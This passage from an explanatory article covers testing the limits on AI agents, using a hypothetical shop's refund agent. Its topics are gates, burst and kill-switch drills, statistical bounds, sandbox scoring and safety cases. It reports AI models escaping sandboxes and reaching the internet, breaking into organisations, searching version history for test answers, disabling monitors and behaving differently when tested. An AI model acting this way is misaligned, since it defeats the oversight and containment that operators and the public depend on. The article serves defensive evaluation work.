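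These proofs don't rule out useful checkers. A checker can still be right about many programs, or it can refuse every program it can't prove safe. The proofs also assume unlimited time and memory. An agent that must stop after 20 tool calls can make only a finite number of call sequences, although nobody could examine them all. With five tools that each accept 100 different inputs, there are 500 possible calls at each step and about 10⁵⁴ sequences in total.

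Enforcing a limit is much easier at a gate, meaning software that every request for an effect must pass through. McCann recommends letting the agent's program compute anything but allowing it only to describe the effect it wants, for example as an amount and a card number. The gate checks the description and then carries out the effect or refuses. It can reject a $30 payment that exceeds a $20 limit without predicting what the program will do next.

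McCann, who works for the company Mashin, reports 454 machine-checked theorems in support of this argument. The theorems concern a formal model, but a real installation may have a path around the gate. In one of his examples, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive data but doesn't check the web addresses the agent requests, which can carry the same data. He also acknowledges that a gate will enforce a bad policy. If someone types $2,000 instead of $20 when setting the cap, the gate will approve a $1,900 refund.

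A gate that checks each request separately will approve ten coupons that together exceed the shop's limit, or a valid change to the record of the wrong customer named John. So the shop still has to test whether its policy is right and whether every effect passes through the gate.

### Trying to break each limit

The shop can run these tests in a copy of its systems, with harmless stand-ins for anything it would mind losing, such as invented customers, a mailbox it owns instead of a stranger's, and a marked file instead of a secret.

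Testers start with the list of effects and attempt each forbidden one with every tool that might produce it. They should send the requests directly to the gate, because an agent asked to make them may refuse, leaving the gate untested. They should also confirm that each request succeeds with the limit switched off, because a test email that fails when the mail server is down looks like a successful block.

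Some tests should assume that one defence has already failed. OpenAI announced in August that it had designed its network controls so that taking over one workload or supporting service would not, by itself, give access to the internet. The shop can check a claim like this by giving testers administrator control of its package server and asking them to reach a website from there.

To test a spending cap, the shop can put $10 in a test account and have 40 agents each request $2 at the same moment. Exactly five requests should succeed. Testers then restart the agents, check whether the counter resets, and look for half-finished work.

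Testing a rate limit requires a similar burst of requests. If a token bucket holds 10 refunds and gains 2 a minute, testers can send a few hundred refund requests at once from several accounts and keep sending them for 45 minutes. Ten refunds should go through immediately, and no more than 100 should go through in total.

Backups need a restore drill. A manager deletes the test copy of a shop's order database without warning, preferably on a day when the database administrator is away. The remaining staff restore it from the written instructions and record how long this takes and how much recent work is missing. If the shop takes 200 orders a day and backs up every night, it could lose up to 200 orders. Testers should also try to delete the backup with the agent's own credentials, and the attempt should fail.

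Staff should test stopping the agent with its monitor switched off, because the monitor may crash or an agent may disable it. Ideally, the agent pauses automatically when the monitor stops responding. If it doesn't, a person must be able to stop it without waiting for an alert. Staff should time each test until the agent's effects end, since it may have started a program on another machine or left 50 emails in a queue.

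OpenAI has built a stop control that halts further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research job to shut itself down. But people can take much longer to give the order. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

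A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. It later proposed that a run should pause automatically when nobody acknowledges such an alert in time, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The automatic pause alone wouldn't have stopped the September run, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. A drill should therefore use an ambiguous alert, so that staff practise deciding whether to pause. If the shop's staff take 90 minutes to stop its agent instead of the 45 the shop assumed, the agent can refund up to $3,800 rather than $2,000.

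A recording of an earlier incident can be used to test a monitor. OpenAI replayed the July activity with its new monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the designers knew about the incident when they built the monitoring, and agents in a recording can't change tactics in response to it.

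Random checks can help find unfamiliar failures. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen. If reviewers found three problems in that sample, the screen would have missed about 60 in all. This estimate excludes problems the reviewers also miss. OpenAI's frontier training runs skip the first screen and go straight to the next stage of review.

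### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the shop gives its agent 300 realistic complaints, and the agent never sends one customer's address to another. If the agent leaks an address with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For n trials, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

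If the true failure rate were above about 1%, the shop would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials.

A bound of 1% may not be good enough, because an agent that handles 100 complaints a day could stay within it and still leak an address a day on average. The shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in 10,000. A single failure in the original 300 trials would have raised the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

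Small tests are especially likely to miss rare disasters. In the test runs Anthropic reviewed, its models broke into real organisations in about one of every 23,500 runs. At that rate, 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one break-in.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers try 30 complaints ten times each, they get 300 results. But if each complaint either always fools the agent or never does, only 30 of those results are independent, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. Testers also need to reset the system between trials, because an agent can reuse what an earlier agent left behind, as happened at AISI.

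### Stronger models and deliberate search

The 3/n bound applies only to the model tested, and only on work similar to the test. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around unwritten restrictions. Its Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. A new model may therefore handle the shop's 300 ordinary complaints better and still be more likely to get past its limits.

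Random testing also fails to predict how often a gate will fail against a system that searches for weaknesses. Suppose a bug lets one particular request in a million past the gate. A test of three hundred random requests has a 0.03% chance of including it. An agent that finds the bug by studying the gate's code can use it every time, which raises the failure rate from one in a million to 100% with no change to the gate.

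Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track this and set thresholds at which they block a run. If an agent behaves well in the 300 trials because it recognises them as a test, the shop has measured only how it behaves when tested.

The best available test of whether limits will hold against a capable AI system is to have another capable system search for ways around them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of its strongest models that continually try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, these tests found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate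 across isolated tasks. OpenAI had already strengthened its containment after July, so the findings weaken the case for trusting any single layer because its design looks strong.

If a model searches for a way past the limits and finds none, the result doesn't give a failure rate. Testers can report which model searched, for how long, with what budget and with what access, so that readers can judge how much a real attacker would have to exceed that effort. The search is also risky, because a model that succeeds has escaped, so testers need a second boundary around the one they are testing.

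### Scoring a sandbox

A buyer who can't run such a search may want a way to compare products. *Agent sandbox taxonomy* explains a March 2026 proposal for scoring the strength of each of seven sandbox layers from 0 to 4: isolation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging.

| Strength | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit | An open network connection |
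| 1 | The program can ignore the limit | A setting that asks programs to use an approved route |
| 2 | The program can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it | A filter outside the sandbox |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it while the program runs | Kernel rules on which files a program may open |
| 4 | The protected thing isn't in the sandbox at all | No network device |

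A separate score from 0 to 3 measures granularity, or how finely someone can adjust the limit. An on-off switch scores 1, a list of allowed or blocked items scores 2, and separate rules for each resource score 3. A sandbox with no network device would presumably get 4 for strength but only 1 for granularity, which fairly reflects the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of the software company Coder, counts a sandbox as protected against data theft only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. If a company stacks several products, the highest score at each layer counts.

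Taking the highest score can be too generous. When Singh and Srinivasa added a trusted program outside a strict sandbox, secrets passed through the new route even though the sandbox was as strong as before. The scale also grades the type of mechanism without measuring its flaws. It gives very small virtual machines the top score for isolation, but OpenAI's testing agents escaped from hardened virtual machines.

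The Coder executive identifies two other gaps in the scale. It has no layer for responding to a sandbox failure, such as a kill switch or replacing stolen credentials, and its logging score omits how quickly an alert reaches a person, a delay that mattered a great deal in July. When he tried to score OpenAI's July sandbox from public information, he could only estimate some layers and found no information on resource limits and files.

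The project has scored 26 products, but mostly from their documentation. It also supplies a program that tests a running sandbox, and a buyer should give that program's results more weight than the published scores.

### Safety cases

Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries collect such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

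The shop might claim that its American refund agent can't pay out more than $2,000 before staff stop it. The shop would have to support several smaller claims, and would probably add one about privacy.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $20 | The code and a test of every amount |
| The agent issues at most 100 refunds in 45 minutes | Burst tests from many accounts at once |
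| Staff stop the agent within 45 minutes | Times from unannounced drills, including at night |
| The agent can't pay by any other route | A list of every credential that can move money, and a search by the strongest available model |
| The agent rarely reveals a customer's address | Independent trials on varied complaints |

The weakest part is the claim that no other route exists, because failing to find one doesn't prove it. The $2,000 figure depends on that claim as much as on the cap. The figure excludes leaked addresses, so the shop has to decide separately what failure rate it can accept.

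Lee and colleagues explain why traditional safety cases don't transfer easily to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and analyse its known failure modes, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do after training it. A safety case based on external limits avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't need to explain how the agent chooses refunds. But the difficulty remains for the claim about other routes, because whether a route is usable depends on the model's ability to find it.

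In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, developers should test containment by using versions of the model saved during training to attack their sandboxes, the surrounding infrastructure and every service the model could touch. They should store the agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. Those in charge of the training are also held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

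The demand to attack every reachable service responds directly to the July escape, in which agents got out through a service they were allowed to use. The individual vetoes are useful because one doubtful manager can stop a run without persuading the rest. But the reviewers work for a company that loses time and money whenever a run stops. Lee and colleagues suggest that government bodies or accredited outsiders check safety cases independently, which would reduce this conflict of interest. The September guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning. By November, however, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release.

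### When to test again

Evidence about limits goes out of date, and researchers have paid little attention to how quickly. Of the 262 papers on testing agents that Mirto and colleagues surveyed, only 14 were mainly about whether results stay valid over time. At a minimum, the shop should test again after any of these changes:

- **A new model.** The shop has to repeat the trials and searches from the beginning. It may not know when to do so, because, as Lee and colleagues warn, a provider can update a model without telling its customers. The shop can ask for a fixed version, or run a short set of trials every day to detect a change.
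- **A new tool.** Testers should try it together with the existing tools, since a harmful result may need more than one of them.
- **A new permission.** Raising the refund cap from $20 to $40 doubles the worst case, even if every other limit holds.
- **A new connected service.** The shop should work out again what the agent could reach through a chain of services, then repeat the tests with the new service under the testers' control.

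A larger compute budget also calls for new trials, and so does a newly discovered flaw in the sandbox software.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a broader, industry-wide trigger. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They suggest measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. That would prompt a review before a much stronger model arrives, but not when somebody connects an old model to a bank account.
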